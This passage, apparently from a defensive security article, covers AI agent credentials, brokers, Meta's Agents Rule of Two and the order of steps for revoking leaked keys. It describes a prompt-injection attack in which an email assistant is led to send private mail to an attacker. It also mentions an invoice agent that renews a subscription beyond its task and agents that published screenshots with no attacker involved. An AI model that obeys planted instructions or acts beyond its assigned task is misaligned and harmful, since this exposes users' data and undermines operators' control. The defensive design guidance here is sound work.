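The broker can limit the triage agent to reading bug reports, adding labels from a fixed list and posting one comment on the report that started the run. A request to delete a branch then fails, however convincing the planted text was. An attacker can still get the agent to post a false finding or recommend a malicious package, so readers shouldn't trust its comments just because they come from the project's account.

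Rules are harder to write for an agent with varied tasks. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount might both be within its limits, but renewing a contract isn't part of processing invoices. The rules therefore have to reflect the task as well as the vendor and the amount. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, verifying that a set of rules matches what a user meant by a plain-language request is an open research problem.

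| Limit | Effect on a thief with a copy of the key | Effect on a misled agent using a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | He can do less | It can do less |
| Short lifetime | The copy soon stops working | Little, if the broker renews the key during the job |
| Binding to one client | The copy fails elsewhere | None |
| Checks in the broker | None, if he can contact the service directly | The broker refuses requests outside the rules |

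### The Agents Rule of Two

Some combinations of access are risky even with all these limits. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
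- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A damaging injection usually needs an agent that reads untrusted input, has access to private data and can send data out without approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing planted instructions, collects private messages from the inbox and sends them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no private data, or can't send anything without approval. Meta therefore recommends giving an agent at most two of the three abilities, and Microsoft recommends the same for AI workflows on GitHub.

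A broker alone doesn't make the triage agent comply, because the agent can still use any access the key provides. The maintainers could run the agent only on reports from trusted people, but its purpose is to sort reports from strangers. A person could approve each comment, but that would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save. The best option is to remove the sensitive access. An agent that works only with public code and can only post one comment on a public report has little of value to leak or damage.

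That option isn't available for many useful tasks. A customer service agent may have to read a stranger's message, look up a private account and send a reply. A coding agent may need to read public documentation, work on private code and upload the result. Neither agent can do all of this in one session without supervision under the rule. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, which searches the web and has the user's personal information, must ask before every booking or payment.

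Meta concedes that asking users for approval can be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background, and that users may approve requests blindly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, which suggests that blind approval is a real danger.

Splitting the work into stages can sometimes avoid the need for approval. Meta suggests that an agent could research a question on the internet, then permanently lose outside communication before it gets access to internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any planted text the agent read during research is still in its context. The agent could still make bad changes to the internal systems, so its ability to change them needs limits too.

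Untrusted input, under this rule, has to include packages as well as text, which is easy to overlook. Another of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only text from approved authors. If that agent installs a public package, it runs a stranger's code with its own access, even though no stranger's text reached the model. Meta also doesn't claim that the rule prevents agents' own mistakes, and the rule wouldn't have stopped the agents that published their companies' screenshots with no attacker involved.

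### Revoke first, then investigate

If a key may have leaked, its owner should usually revoke it before finding out how it leaked. Deleting the comment or file that exposed the key isn't enough, because someone may already have a copy. In Codatus's test, 38 of the 139 outside uses came after the repository was private again.

Many owners delete an exposed key without revoking it. Demir and colleagues notified the owners of the exposed keys they found. Within two weeks, the number of keys still visible on the websites had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. After 172 days, about 44% of the keys that had worked at the start no longer did.

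Owners can't count on the service to act in time either. GitHub reported Codatus' exposed keys to AWS, but AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to restrict them. Help Net Security notes that these restrictions block only some kinds of misuse, so owners still have to disable the keys.

Replacing a key quickly takes preparation. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public GitHub repository for almost six months. Nine automated warnings went unanswered. After a reporter alerted CISA, it took over two days to disable the AWS keys and many of the other secrets. CISA attributed the delay to the complexity of its systems and their connections with partners. It found no sign in its logs that anyone had used the credentials outside its own environments. A key is easier to replace if a broker holds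 the only copy, because the new key then goes in only one place.

For the triage agent, the maintainers should stop the job as well as revoke its keys. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid, and that revoking a token doesn't stop work already in progress. Tokens that a broker has already issued may keep working until they expire. The maintainers should then check that the old keys no longer work, since Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

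Next, the maintainers can investigate using the broker's log and each service's usage records. They also need to replace any other secret the same code could have read. CISA replaced every credential in the environments the contractor had administered, not just the ones in the repository. The maintainers should also look for changes that would outlast the stolen key, such as new tokens, altered workflows and unfamiliar package releases.

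The advice to revoke a stolen token first does not apply to the worm that Akamai describes. The worm left a program running on the victim's machine that used the stolen token and deleted the user's home directory if someone revoked the token. According to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, one company planned to disconnect any infected machine from the network, copy its disk and confirm that the deletion program could no longer run, and only then replace the keys.

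This order protects the files but gives the thief more time to use the key. A temporary CI runner holds little worth saving, so the maintainers should revoke the key immediately. On a developer's laptop, they can shut the machine down first, which takes seconds, and then revoke the key from another computer. They can copy the disk afterwards, as long as nobody restarts the laptop normally before then.
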